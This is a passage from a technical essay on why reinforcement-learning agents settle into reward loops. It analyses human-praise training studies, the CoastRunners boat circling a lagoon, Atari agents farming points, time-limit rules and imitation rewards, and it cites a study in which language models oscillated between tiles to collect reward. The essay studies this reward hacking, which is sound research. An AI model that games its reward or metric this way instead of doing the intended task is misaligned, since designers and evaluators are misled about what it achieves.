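The cycles came from which moves people praised. A general bias towards praise can't explain them, because the average response across all the moves was almost exactly zero. About two fifths of participants rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. A similar number rewarded the dog for being on the path, whichever way it was walking, so it could earn praise by going back and forth.

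In a second set of experiments, Ho and colleagues showed participants a dog whose behaviour improved on a fixed schedule. Participants reduced their praise slowly once the dog had learned the task. After two days of perfect performance, the six-step lap still earned an average reward of 0.67. After seven days, it earned 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero, but participants were still rewarding the intermediate steps when the experiment ended.

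The third set let participants train learners that responded to their feedback. Some learners maximised reward. Others treated it as evidence about which policy the teacher had in mind, using Bayes' rule:

P(π | feedback) ∝ P(π) · P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π) · P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π) · …

Here π is a possible target policy, and f₁ is the feedback the learner received for taking action a₁ in state s₁. Praise for an action makes policies that include it more probable, and punishment makes them less probable. The learner doesn't treat praise as reward to accumulate, so it gains nothing by going round a loop.

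The 180 participants in each of the three experiments taught both kinds of learner to stay on the path, but were much more successful at teaching the learners that interpreted feedback to enter the house. The reward-maximising learners tended to stay outside collecting praise. They could be taught to enter, since a simulated teacher succeeded with every type of learner by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing steps into the garden or backwards along the path. But people did not reduce their praise more when a learner was exploiting it. The results were similar when the virtual learner was a four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

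In the first of these experiments, learners that were better at maximising reward were harder to teach. Those that planned ahead did worse than those that learned by trial and error, much as the thorough planner did in Knox and Stone's episodic maze with the pit.

The two research groups got different results on how much people adapt. Many of Knox and Stone's trainers switched to mostly punishing, while Ho's participants largely kept praising. Ho's participants may have had too little time to adapt, since their learners took at most 100 steps in total, whereas a session in Knox and Stone's maze could last 300, with much longer spells of obvious circling. Either way, an agent that works only if its trainer notices the problem and praises sparingly is a poor fit for most people.

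Sarin, Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in how people understand punishment (*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, 2021). Participants expected a harmless punishment that carried a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

### Changing the interpretation instead of the discount factor

If praise means "that was the right move", a trainer who praises a step towards the goal has already considered where it leads, and an agent that also adds up future praise counts the future twice. This would explain the success of γ = 0, where the agent picks the action its trainer would rate highest. A generous trainer does no harm in that case, provided the generosity raises the ratings of all the actions in a state by about the same amount.

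Later work makes this idea precise for a different kind of feedback, in which people compare two short clips of behaviour and choose the better one. The usual method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to the best possible. This assumption described people's choices better and led to better policies.

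For example, suppose every step gives a reward of −1. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away from it. Both have a total reward of −2, so the usual method predicts no preference. But each step away wastes two steps, one to take it and one to undo it, so the second clip has a regret of 4 and the first has a regret of 0.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, by Knox, Stone and others, examines what happens when a learner treats such judgements as ordinary reward. The learner acquires an estimate of each action's advantage, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. If the estimates were exact, no loop could add up to more than zero, and the best policy would be the same at every discount factor. In effect, the person would have supplied the ideal shaping reward, which uses each state's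 optimal value as its potential.

But the estimates are never exact, and if errors push the best action's estimate above zero in enough states, a loop through those states can have a positive total. An agent that adds up the estimates may then circle. The paper therefore recommends choosing the action with the highest estimate rather than adding estimates up. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) trains the policy directly on people's choices, without learning a reward function or using reinforcement learning.

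The drawback, as the blocked route showed, is that judgements about individual actions don't necessarily tell an agent what to do when its circumstances change. Ho and colleagues make the same objection to low discount factors. A learner could instead try to infer the teacher's goal. Some of the learners in their study came close to this by considering only policies that would be optimal if each tile had a value of −1, 0 or 1. In the first interactive experiment, these learners were harder to teach than ones that considered every possible policy, because they initially took praise on the path to mean that the path itself was valuable. They could still learn the task, but only after the teacher's feedback ruled out that interpretation.

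Recent studies have also tried to help people give better feedback or choose better rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) gave people a score for how well a reward function agreed with their ranking of behaviour, which helped most of them select better reward functions. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) had eight people rate whole stretches of behaviour instead of single moves, and reports that its method worked well despite differences between the raters.

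*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is the study closest to the problem of misread praise. It taught people to judge clips by either total reward or regret, then trained agents using the matching interpretation of those judgments. Teaching people to use regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than no such training, while teaching them to add up rewards gave comparatively poor results. The participants had learned the task's true reward function beforehand, which people giving feedback in practice usually don't know.

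## The CoastRunners boat and how learning settles into a loop

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on it with the game's own score as the reward. OpenAI explains that players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that earning a high score would involve finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

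The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to drive in a large circle, timed so that it hit the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was still 20% higher on average than human players', and higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally.

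OpenAI doesn't report the discount factor, the length of a run, the learning algorithm or the number of points per target, so nobody can repeat the junction calculation for this game. The run length matters most, because a boat that never finishes can only have an average score if something else ends its runs, and the 20% margin depends on when that happens. If the agent scores at a steady rate in the lagoon, doubling the run length would roughly double its score, while a boat that had already finished would presumably gain nothing. In a short enough run, a boat following the normal course might have scored higher. OpenAI also mentions no points for crossing the finish line, so the agent may have given up only the targets further along the route by circling.

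### Score or shaping reward

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe the case differently in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article. They say the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, which changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles. They use the case to illustrate what can go wrong when shaping is not potential-based.

The remedy depends on which account is right. If the blocks were a shaping reward added to an original reward for finishing, the designer could replace the block reward with a difference in potential, and the best policy would again be whatever the original reward favours. If the blocks were the original reward, potential-based shaping can't help, because it preserves the best policy, which is to keep circling. The designer has to change the score, for example by counting each target only once or by adding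 a large enough reward for finishing.

OpenAI's account, which describes the targets as the game's scoring system, is the one to follow because its researchers ran the experiment. DeepMind's description does fit the way a person might play, since someone who already wants to win the race can treat the targets as a bonus. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* examines reward functions that mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to it. The CoastRunners score seems to be an extreme case because it rewarded the agent only for the means.

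### A boat race small enough to calculate

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a simplified version of the game with known rewards. The map in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) shows the track as a ring of eight tiles around a wall. The corner tiles are plain, and the four tiles between them have arrows pointing clockwise. The agent loses 1 point every step and gains 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow. There is no finish line, and an episode lasts 100 steps.

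A full lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4, or 0.5 per step. The agent can also step onto an arrow tile, step back and repeat. Each round trip takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1, which is also 0.5 per step.

The two policies produce the same sequence of rewards (2, −1, 2, −1 and so on), so they tie under every objective in this reference. Both earn 50 in an episode of 100 steps, and both are worth about 50.75 over an endless run with γ = 0.99. No other policy does better, because no two arrow tiles are next to each other, so the agent can't collect the reward on consecutive steps. Raising the penalty per step doesn't break the tie. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the loop scored more than the race.

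Leike and colleagues also gave each boat a score hidden from it, its clockwise moves minus its counter-clockwise ones. They trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each with γ = 0.99. Both learned to collect a high reward, but they moved back and forth on the track instead of completing laps.

The tie may explain much of this. At a corner, the agent's only good move is clockwise onto the next arrow tile. On an arrow tile, it has two equally good moves, forward to the next corner or back to the last one. It completes laps only if it learns to go forward on all four arrow tiles. If each choice were an independent coin flip, that would happen one time in 16. In the other 15 cases, the agent would reach the first tile where it had learned to go back, then keep moving between that tile and the corner before it.

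### A reward for progress

Leike and colleagues suggest that one way to understand the problem is that the reward is not potential-based. That identifies the fault, but a potential that depends only on the boat's position would not fix it. A full lap ends where it began, so its shaping rewards would cancel, just as they do for stepping back and forth. Only the step penalty would remain, and the two policies would tie again at −1 per step.

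A better reward is net progress. The boat gains 1 for each clockwise step and loses 1 for each counter-clockwise step. The table compares the three versions.

| Reward | One lap (8 steps) | One reversal (2 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 per arrow, −1 per step | 4 | 1 |
| Potential based on position, −1 per step | −8 | −2 |
| Net progress | 8 | 0 |

Leike and colleagues scored their agents on net progress but hid that score from them. To get ten well-behaved agents for this track, *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) trained them on the hidden score. It notes that an agent trained only on the arrow reward discovers the exploit by itself.

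In CoastRunners, a circle in the lagoon would earn nothing under such a reward, because it brings the boat back to the same point on the course. Completing the course would earn a reward equal to the course's full length. A slow boat would earn the same total as a fast one, so the designer would still need discounting or a penalty for each time step to make the boat hurry.

Designers of racing agents commonly use this kind of reward. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) projected the car's position onto the centre line of the track and rewarded the change since the previous step, so a car that reverses loses what it had gained. With discounting, going back and forth still earns a little, as it does under any reward that is a plain difference in potential. At γ = 0.99, a car that alternates forever between one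 metre forward and one metre back collects a discounted total of only about 0.5, while a car that drives forward one metre per step collects 100.

The resulting agent beat the fastest human lap in all three of its tests, two of which had more than 50,000 human entrants. But the progress reward had other side effects. Without a penalty for touching the walls, the car scraped along them instead of braking for sharp bends. A fixed penalty for each contact either made no difference or taught the car to brake fully and stand still. Fuchs and colleagues solved this by making the penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed.

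Course progress is also the basis of the reward in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) and part of the default reward in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026). *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (Bári et al., 2025) adds a bonus for finishing the lap and ends the episode with a penalty if the car turns back or makes too little progress within a set time. The progress rule would penalize and stop a boat circling in a lagoon, whatever its score.

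### How a loop takes hold

These sums establish which behaviour earns the most, but a learner has to discover that by trial and error. At the junction, with γ = 0.99, looping forever is worth 24.62 and going to the goal is worth 9.51. Suppose a learner has already been to the goal and has the right estimate for that road, while its estimate for the loop is still zero. It then explores the loop by running lap after lap. After each one, it sets its estimate to the reward from the lap plus the discounted value of running another:

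new estimate = γ³ + γ⁴ × old estimate

| Laps completed | Estimate for the loop | Estimate for the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 9.51 |
| 5 | 4.48 | 9.51 |
| 10 | 8.15 | 9.51 |
| 12 | 9.42 | 9.51 |
| 13 | 10.02 | 9.51 |
| 50 | 21.33 | 9.51 |

The goal looks better than the loop until the 13th lap. Most learners move an estimate only part of the way after each experience, to avoid overreacting to chance. If this agent moved its estimate a tenth of the way each time, the loop would need 124 laps to overtake the goal. Until then, the agent would head for the goal whenever it wasn't exploring, and a designer who tested it would find nothing wrong. Knox and Stone's mountain car agents also performed well for a while before they collapsed into circling.

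The delay depends on the algorithm. Q-learning, a common method, calculates values as if the agent will take the highest-valued action next, whatever it actually does. After a single lap, the loop's estimated value would be γ³ + γ⁴ × 9.51 = 10.11, where 9.51 is the value of then going to the goal, so the agent would immediately prefer the loop.

In both versions, the learner is moving towards the optimal policy. But a learner can also get caught in a loop that is worse than the goal. At γ = 0.95, the goal is worth 7.74 and the loop 4.62. Suppose the learner doesn't know either value yet and can turn back to the junction after each of the first five steps towards the goal. It must then make six correct choices in a row to reach the goal. If it chooses at random between two options each time, it succeeds on one attempt in 64. It needs only one choice to enter the loop, so it will probably find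 the loop's reward first.

Each lap then raises the estimates for the loop and for turning back, since turning back leads to the junction and another lap. The estimates for the steps towards the goal are still zero. If the agent now takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and chooses at random otherwise, it makes each correct choice only 5% of the time, so it reaches the goal on one attempt in 64 million.

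Raising the goal's reward from 10 to a million would make no difference to an agent that never gets there. The designer has to help the agent explore, for example by starting some episodes close to the goal or raising the agent's initial value estimates.

Both explanations appear in experiments with language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned the boat race into text and cut the episodes to 50 steps. The prompts gave the models the map and the possible moves, but not the objective or the rewards. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini began stepping back and forth between two tiles. In one episode, it did so from step 36 onwards, and its written reasoning included a remark that it had been oscillating. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps, with an average reward of 24.07 and a hidden score of 48.42 out of a possible 50.

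Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Their main training method generates a group of attempts from the same starting point and reinforces the ones that do better than the rest. At every size, the models settled on going back and forth over one arrow tile. The two largest ended up with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near zero. The models had scored poorly on both before training, so training created the gap.

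Çağatan and Zhao call this a failure of exploration. The models found the nearby reward immediately and never tried a full lap. This may well be how the habit formed, but more exploration wouldn't necessarily have fixed it. Perfect laps and perfect reversals both earn 25 in 50 steps, and laps are better only by the hidden score. Even if a model had tried a lap, the lap would have scored no better than the reversals in the same group, so training would not have reinforced it.

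Their island task is a clearer case of a learner that got stuck. The models had to reach a goal without entering the water. Each step reduced the reward by 1, and entering the water ended the episode. The models learned to head straight for the water, like the learner that settles on the pit near the junction, although reaching the goal would have earned far more reward. In one run, the largest model learned to reach the goal and scored close to the maximum.

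### What the boat was pursuing

Jack Clark, who wrote OpenAI's account with Dario Amodei, retold the story nine years later in a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). In his retelling, the three targets become a single high-score barrel, and the boat sets itself on fire so that it can hit the barrel again. The original account mentions the fires only as mishaps along the way. Clark also calls the high score the boat's goal, which is a common way to describe such cases but a stronger claim than the experiment supports.

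Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against assuming that a trained agent seeks reward. During training, reward changes the agent by strengthening whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for hitting a target after a left turn becomes more likely to turn left in similar situations. This process doesn't require the agent to represent the reward, let alone want it. Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

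Suppose the targets in the lagoon stopped giving points after training, and the boat could see on the screen that its score was no longer rising. A boat pursuing the score would look for points elsewhere, while one that had only learned to circle and hit targets would keep doing that. Both would behave identically in the original game, and OpenAI doesn't describe a test like this.

The reward is still at fault under Turner's argument, because a boat with no interest in its score will circle if the score has strengthened circling. But the argument changes how to interpret the optimality calculation. The calculation identifies the behaviour that training would reward most if the agent tried it, and is only weak evidence of what the agent is aiming for. The agent may never try that behaviour. Turner points out that the proofs that learners converge on an optimal policy assume conditions that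 don't hold for real-world agents, which won't try every action.

A note added in 2023 limits the essay to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without a model of their environment. A question posted in response to the essay, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. Knox and Stone's planning agents are an example, since they were designed to pursue predicted reward.

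OpenAI doesn't name the algorithm that trained its boat, so it isn't clear how well Turner's argument applies there. In the gridworld boat race, the choice of algorithm made little difference, since the boats trained with A2C and Rainbow both moved back and forth. A2C adjusts its policy directly, as in the cases Turner has in mind, while Rainbow estimates future reward and picks the action with the highest estimate.

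The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy. OpenAI first suggests having the agent learn from human demonstrations, since the vast majority of people would try to finish the course. An agent that started by copying them would get its early rewards from targets on the way to the finish, and training would reinforce driving along the course. It might never spend long enough in the lagoon to learn to circle there. But circling the lagoon would still score higher. If the agent kept learning from the score and kept exploring, each accidental lap there would make another one more likely.

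## Atari agents that farm points, and the effect of time limits

Papers on Atari games usually give more training details than OpenAI's account of the boat, so it is easier to work out why their agents looped. Most use the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of more than 60 games for the Atari 2600 console, and treat each game's score as both the reward and the measure of success.

### Qbert

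In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and finishes a level by changing the colour of every cube. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train agents to play it. This method compares the scores of whole games instead of estimating the value of each action. Every round, it makes 798 copies of a neural network, adds small random changes to each, and has each copy play one game. It then moves the network towards a weighted average of the 50 highest scorers. A point scored late in the game counts as much as an early one, so discounting can't cause any loop these agents learn.

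One agent scored some points at the start and then stopped progressing through the level. It waited until a purple enemy was right next to it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy gave it enough points to earn an extra one, so it repeated the jump.

The enemy and the lost life both return on each lap, so the agent ends the lap with as many lives as before and a higher score, which makes this a positive cycle. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't report how many points the agent earns for a lap or for finishing a level. They limited games to 25,000 steps, or about 28 minutes if each step is one decision, and an agent that keeps replacing its lost lives can keep scoring until the limit.

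The loop also depended on when a training episode ended. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes continue after a lost life so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, point out that several well-known Atari agents, including Rainbow, trained on episodes that ended at the first lost life. Under that rule, the jump would have earned only the points for one enemy.

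A second agent found a bug. It finished the first level and then jumped between platforms, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink, the game stayed on the same level, and the score rose to nearly a million. The agent triggered the bug in only 8 of 30 test games. The best of the three training runs averaged 263,242 points, which is consistent with eight scores near a million and 22 low ones. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

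Both agents succeeded by the benchmark's measure, which is based on points and doesn't require finishing levels, but neither strategy is necessarily optimal. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that their method often got stuck on mediocre solutions. In most Seaquest runs, for example, the submarine sat on the sea floor, shooting left and right until it ran out of oxygen.

### Kangaroo

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys are holding her joey. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) write in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that punching monkeys earns more in total than saving the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight. Their own agents, trained on 20 million frames of play, reached fairly high scores without completing a level. Agents given an additional reward based on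 the distance to the joey completed the level.

Toromanoff and colleagues give a different explanation, which is that their agent failed to explore. It found easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next one. In that case, the score may be a suitable objective, and the agent needs a better way to discover what later levels offer.

Neither paper says how many points a punch or a rescue earns. The agent that Toromanoff and colleagues trained scored 9,567 points with practically no time limit, while the human record is 1,424,600. Much higher scores are therefore possible, and achieving them probably involves climbing, unless the record holder also punched monkeys repeatedly for points. This favours the second explanation for long games, though punching could still be the best strategy in a short one.

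Both explanations may be partly right because of a common training shortcut called reward clipping, which replaces every reward above 1 with 1. Clipping lets a designer use the same settings for games with very different scores, but a large reward then counts the same as a small one. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row produce a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, so the agent learns to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. In Kangaroo, clipping would give the agent no more reward for reaching a new level than for landing a punch.

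At the junction, clipping would cut the reward for reaching the goal from 10 to 1, the same as for a lap. Looping would then be the better choice at every discount factor. This would be true even if reaching the goal restarted the task, because looping would earn 1 every four steps, while going to the goal would earn 1 every six.

Agents can farm points even when rewards aren't clipped. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't clip rewards, and their agent in the game Alien learned to pick up an item that made it invincible, then wait where enemies appear and kill them. It couldn't tell when the invincibility ran out, so the farming didn't last.

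Sources also differ on the player's goal in Kangaroo. The documentation that Delfosse and colleagues quote describes only rescuing the baby. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives the goal as scoring as many points as possible while rescuing the baby. An agent that never leaves the bottom floor fails at the rescue, which both descriptions require, but it can still do well on a benchmark that records only the score.

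*JAXtari* (2026), a new version of the Atari benchmark, includes modified games that could help show why the agent punches monkeys instead of rescuing the joey. One penalises punching monkeys, another removes the monkeys, and a third starts the player on the second floor. If an agent that starts higher up goes on to rescue the joey and scores more, the original agent's problem was exploration. If it climbs back down to the monkeys, the score is the more likely cause.

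### Loops that score badly

Toromanoff and colleagues found another loop in Bank Heist, where a bonus reappears whenever the player changes level. The agent learned to keep collecting the same bonus until the game timed out. They call this a loop on a sub-optimal policy because it failed to reach a good score. The human record is 82,058 points, so the agent could gain much more by playing the rest of the game. The benchmark's aim and the designer's wishes agree in this case, and the loop satisfies neither.

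Toromanoff and colleagues saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. Whether these agents look successful depends on which human score they are compared with. The usual standard is the score of a near-beginner, but Toromanoff and colleagues prefer world records. The table shows how their strongest agent, Rainbow-IQN, performs against both standards after 200 million frames of training, with random play as 0% and the human score as 100%.

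| Game | Agent | Usual human score | World record | Agent vs usual human | Agent vs record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 9,567 | 3,035 | 1,424,600 | 319% | 0.7% |
| Krull | 9,410 | 2,666 | 104,100 | 714% | 7.6% |
| Tutankham | 288 | 168 | 5,384 | 179% | 5.1% |

By the usual standard, all three agents are superhuman, and nobody reading only those percentages would suspect a loop.

### Seven seconds and half an hour

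Most Atari agents learn to maximize discounted reward, but researchers evaluate them on total score. The console shows 60 frames per second, and agents usually repeat each action for four frames, so they make 15 decisions per second. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, or about 6.7 seconds, and a reward one minute away has a weight of about 0.0001. The total score includes every point in a game that may last half an hour.

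Suppose an agent can earn 100 points every 4 seconds by punching a monkey, or 2,000 points every 30 seconds by finishing a level and moving on to another just like it.

| Objective | Punching throughout | Finishing levels |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 122 | 22 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.999 | 1,618 | 3,520 |
| Total over 5 minutes | 7,500 | 20,000 |
| Total over 30 minutes | 45,000 | 120,000 |

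Training at γ = 0.99 favours punching over finishing levels by more than five to one, even though finishing levels would earn nearly three times as much in the test. Raising γ to 0.999 solves the problem here, because finishing a level leads to more reward. Raising γ wouldn't help with clipped rewards, because 450 punches would earn more than 60 levels even over the full half hour.

A short training horizon can also keep an agent from looping, even when looping would score more. Suppose finishing takes 4 seconds, pays 500 points and ends the game, while a loop pays 100 points every 30 seconds. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, finishing has a discounted value of 276 and the loop about 1, so the agent finishes. Without discounting, the loop would earn 6,000 points over half an hour.

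The evolution strategy trains on the same total score that the test measures, so it can favour a slow loop that a discounted learner would ignore. A longer test would probably not have made the extra-life loop in Qbert look like a mistake, because every additional lap adds to that total.

### What a cut-off does to a learner

A time limit in training can also change the value that a learner assigns to a loop. Many algorithms move each estimate towards a target, the reward r plus the discounted estimate for the next state. When a time limit cuts the episode off, the designer can leave out the second part or keep it:

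- **Cut-off as an ending:** target = r
- **Cut-off as an interruption:** target = r + γ × (estimate for the next state)

A learner that uses the first rule and isn't given the time remaining gets conflicting targets for the same state, because the episode continues after some visits and stops after others. Its estimate settles near the average of these targets. If a fraction p of visits to the state end in a cut-off, this has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − p). For an agent that circles until time runs out, p is roughly one divided by the number of steps in the episode.

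With γ = 0.99, the goal is worth 9.51 at the junction. An agent that loops through every episode would value the loop approximately as follows.

| Time limit (steps) | Cut-off as an ending | Cut-off as an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.0 | 24.6 |
| 100 | 12.2 | 24.6 |
| 1,000 | 22.4 | 24.6 |
| 4,500 (five minutes of Atari) | 24.1 | 24.6 |

With a limit of 50 steps, treating cut-offs as endings makes reaching the goal appear more valuable than looping. Treating them as interruptions, and so counting the rewards that would have followed, gives the loop its full value at any episode length. The choice hardly matters in episodes as long as Atari's. Pardo and colleagues suggest that ignoring the time limit does little harm in Atari partly because agents rarely reach the five-minute limit. A looping agent may reach it in every game, but even then only one step in 4,500 is a cut-off.

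However, a short time limit does not reliably stop the looping. An agent that goes straight to the goal is never cut off, so if it then tries a few laps, its estimate of the loop's value can rise well above 8. Once it loops all the time, the cut-offs bring the estimate back down. Pardo and colleagues note that the apparent chance of a cut-off depends on the agent's behaviour, and they link the resulting conflicts to unstable training.

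The experiments compare a learner that treats cut-offs as endings, one that treats them as interruptions, and one that is given the time remaining as input. In a small grid, reaching one goal gives a reward of 50 and reaching another gives 20, each move carries a penalty of 1, and episodes last three steps. The learner that treats cut-offs as endings heads for the nearest goal even when it has too little time to get there. When neither goal can be reached in time, the learner given the time remaining stays put and avoids the penalty for moving. The learner that treats cut-offs as interruptions always heads for the goal worth 50, which is the best plan if the time limit isn't part of the task.

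In the other tests of interruptions, the designers wanted the agent to keep going. Pardo and colleagues trained simulated walking and hopping robots in episodes of 300 steps and then tested them for up to a million. Robots that treated the time limit as an interruption did significantly better than those that treated it as an ending. Even when trained in 200-step episodes, the hopping robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

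They also built a task in which a ball pushes a cube to a target for a reward of 1. The target then moves, which creates a positive cycle by design. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and tests lasted 1,000. The learner that counted rewards beyond the 50-step cut-off reached far more targets.

When every step carries a penalty, treating a time-limit cut-off as an ending makes the learner underestimate the total penalty for wandering. One experiment used a maze with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. The learner stored past steps and practised on them later. When it treated cut-offs as endings, its performance fell sharply as the store grew, because old cut-offs came from behaviour it had since abandoned. When it treated them as interruptions, the size of the store made almost no difference.

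So the better rule for learning to walk indefinitely is also the one that gives an unwanted loop its full value.

### Rules for ending a game

Researchers have disagreed about how long an Atari test should last. One influential set of recommendations limited games to five minutes, while many later papers allowed 30. In games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the longer limit gives about six times the score. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that strong agents can't be compared under such limits, because they all reach the cut-off with nearly the same score.

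They propose removing the limit, apart from a practical maximum of 100 hours, and ending a game after five minutes without reward. They added this "stuck" rule because of emulator bugs. In BattleZone, for example, a game could freeze so that more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game.

Rainbow-IQN's average score was 17.6% of the world record with a five-minute time limit, 20.2% with a 30-minute limit and 30.9% with no limit. The median rose much less, from 2.6% to 3.1%, so most of the gain came from a few games. In Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, the agent was still playing and scoring after 100 hours. Those games have no finish for the agent to avoid, and the benchmark rewards playing forever.

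The stuck rule does not end a loop that keeps earning points. The Bank Heist agent collects a bonus on every lap, and each bonus resets the five-minute timer. The rule does end a loop that earns nothing, such as refusing to serve in Tennis. Agents learn to refuse because their early attempts at playing lose more points than they win.

| Rule | Loop that keeps paying | Loop that pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
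| Fixed limit of 5 or 30 minutes | Runs until the limit | Runs until the limit |
| End after 5 minutes without reward | Can run for 100 hours | Ends after 5 minutes |
| End at the first lost life | Ends only if a lap costs a life | Usually unaffected |
| End after too little progress | Ends | Ends |

Only the last rule in the table, which some racing agents use, directly targets circling. A racetrack has an obvious measure of progress, but someone would have to define progress separately for each of 60 different games, and agents could exploit those definitions too.

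### Newer games, the same loops

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, including two that involve farming in more complex games. In NetHack, a player must retrieve an amulet from a dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Success is so rare that researchers usually train agents on the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed one monster after another.

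In a 2019 StarCraft II benchmark, a team of agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields, some of which grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped create the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents repeatedly damaged these enemies and let them recover. Killing an enemy would have ended this source of reward. Unlike the NetHack score, which measured something the game's designers had chosen, the StarCraft reward was added to guide learning, so the researchers could change it without changing the game. Rewarding each point of damage only once would have removed the incentive to let shields recover.

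Learned rewards can produce loops that earn no points. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent in the detective game Private Eye that moved left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding. A reward model trained on human judgements kept rewarding this behaviour, though the game's score did not change. This kind of loop is easier to catch than the one in Kangaroo because anyone who checks the score can see that something is wrong.

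Language models that write reward functions can also make the bicycle designers' mistake. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) prints rewards that GPT-4o wrote for separate skills in Kangaroo. The climbing skill earns 0.1 for every step on which the kangaroo moves up and loses nothing when she comes down, so she could earn reward indefinitely by going up and down one ladder. The fruit-collecting skill earns 0.5 when a piece of fruit disappears and 0.2 for every step at the position of a bell, which makes the fruit grow back. An agent trained on that reward alone could keep earning it by standing at the bell.

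## Imitation and curiosity rewards: what ending an episode costs the agent

In most of the cases so far, a person designed the rewards or gave them directly. An algorithm can also generate rewards, for example by measuring how closely an agent imitates an expert or how unfamiliar its surroundings are. The formula for these rewards is not written for the particular task, but their sign can still determine whether the agent finishes. An agent normally receives zero reward after an episode ends, so steady positive rewards encourage it to prolong the episode, while steady penalties encourage it to stop.

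### Rewards from a classifier

In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier learns to tell an expert's recorded actions from the agent's. Its score, D, is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert. The agent receives more reward when D is higher, so it learns actions that the classifier can't distinguish from the expert's. If the agent succeeds completely, D is 0.5 for everything it does.

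Researchers use several formulas to turn D into a reward. All increase with D, but their signs differ. Logarithms are natural.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed how the first formula can make an agent loop. In their example, the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. Suppose the agent returns once from the second state to the first before reaching the goal. Moving from the first state to the second makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's, so D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. The final step makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The expert never goes back, so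 D and the reward are both 0 for that step.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent's return is 1.78 if it goes straight to the goal, 2.44 if it goes back once and then finishes, and 34.8 if it loops forever. The classifier gives the wrong step a reward of zero, the lowest it can give, but the agent also gets zero after finishing. Going straight to the goal is the best plan only if γ is below about 0.73.

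The classifier keeps learning, but that doesn't solve the problem. If the agent looped forever, only the expert would take the final step, so D for that step would rise towards 1 and its reward would grow without limit. But the reward would have to reach about 34.5 to beat looping, which would require the classifier to put the chance that the step came from the agent at about one in a thousand trillion. Even then, the agent wouldn't keep finishing, because once it copied the expert perfectly, D would be 0.5 for both of its steps and finishing would be worth only 1.38.

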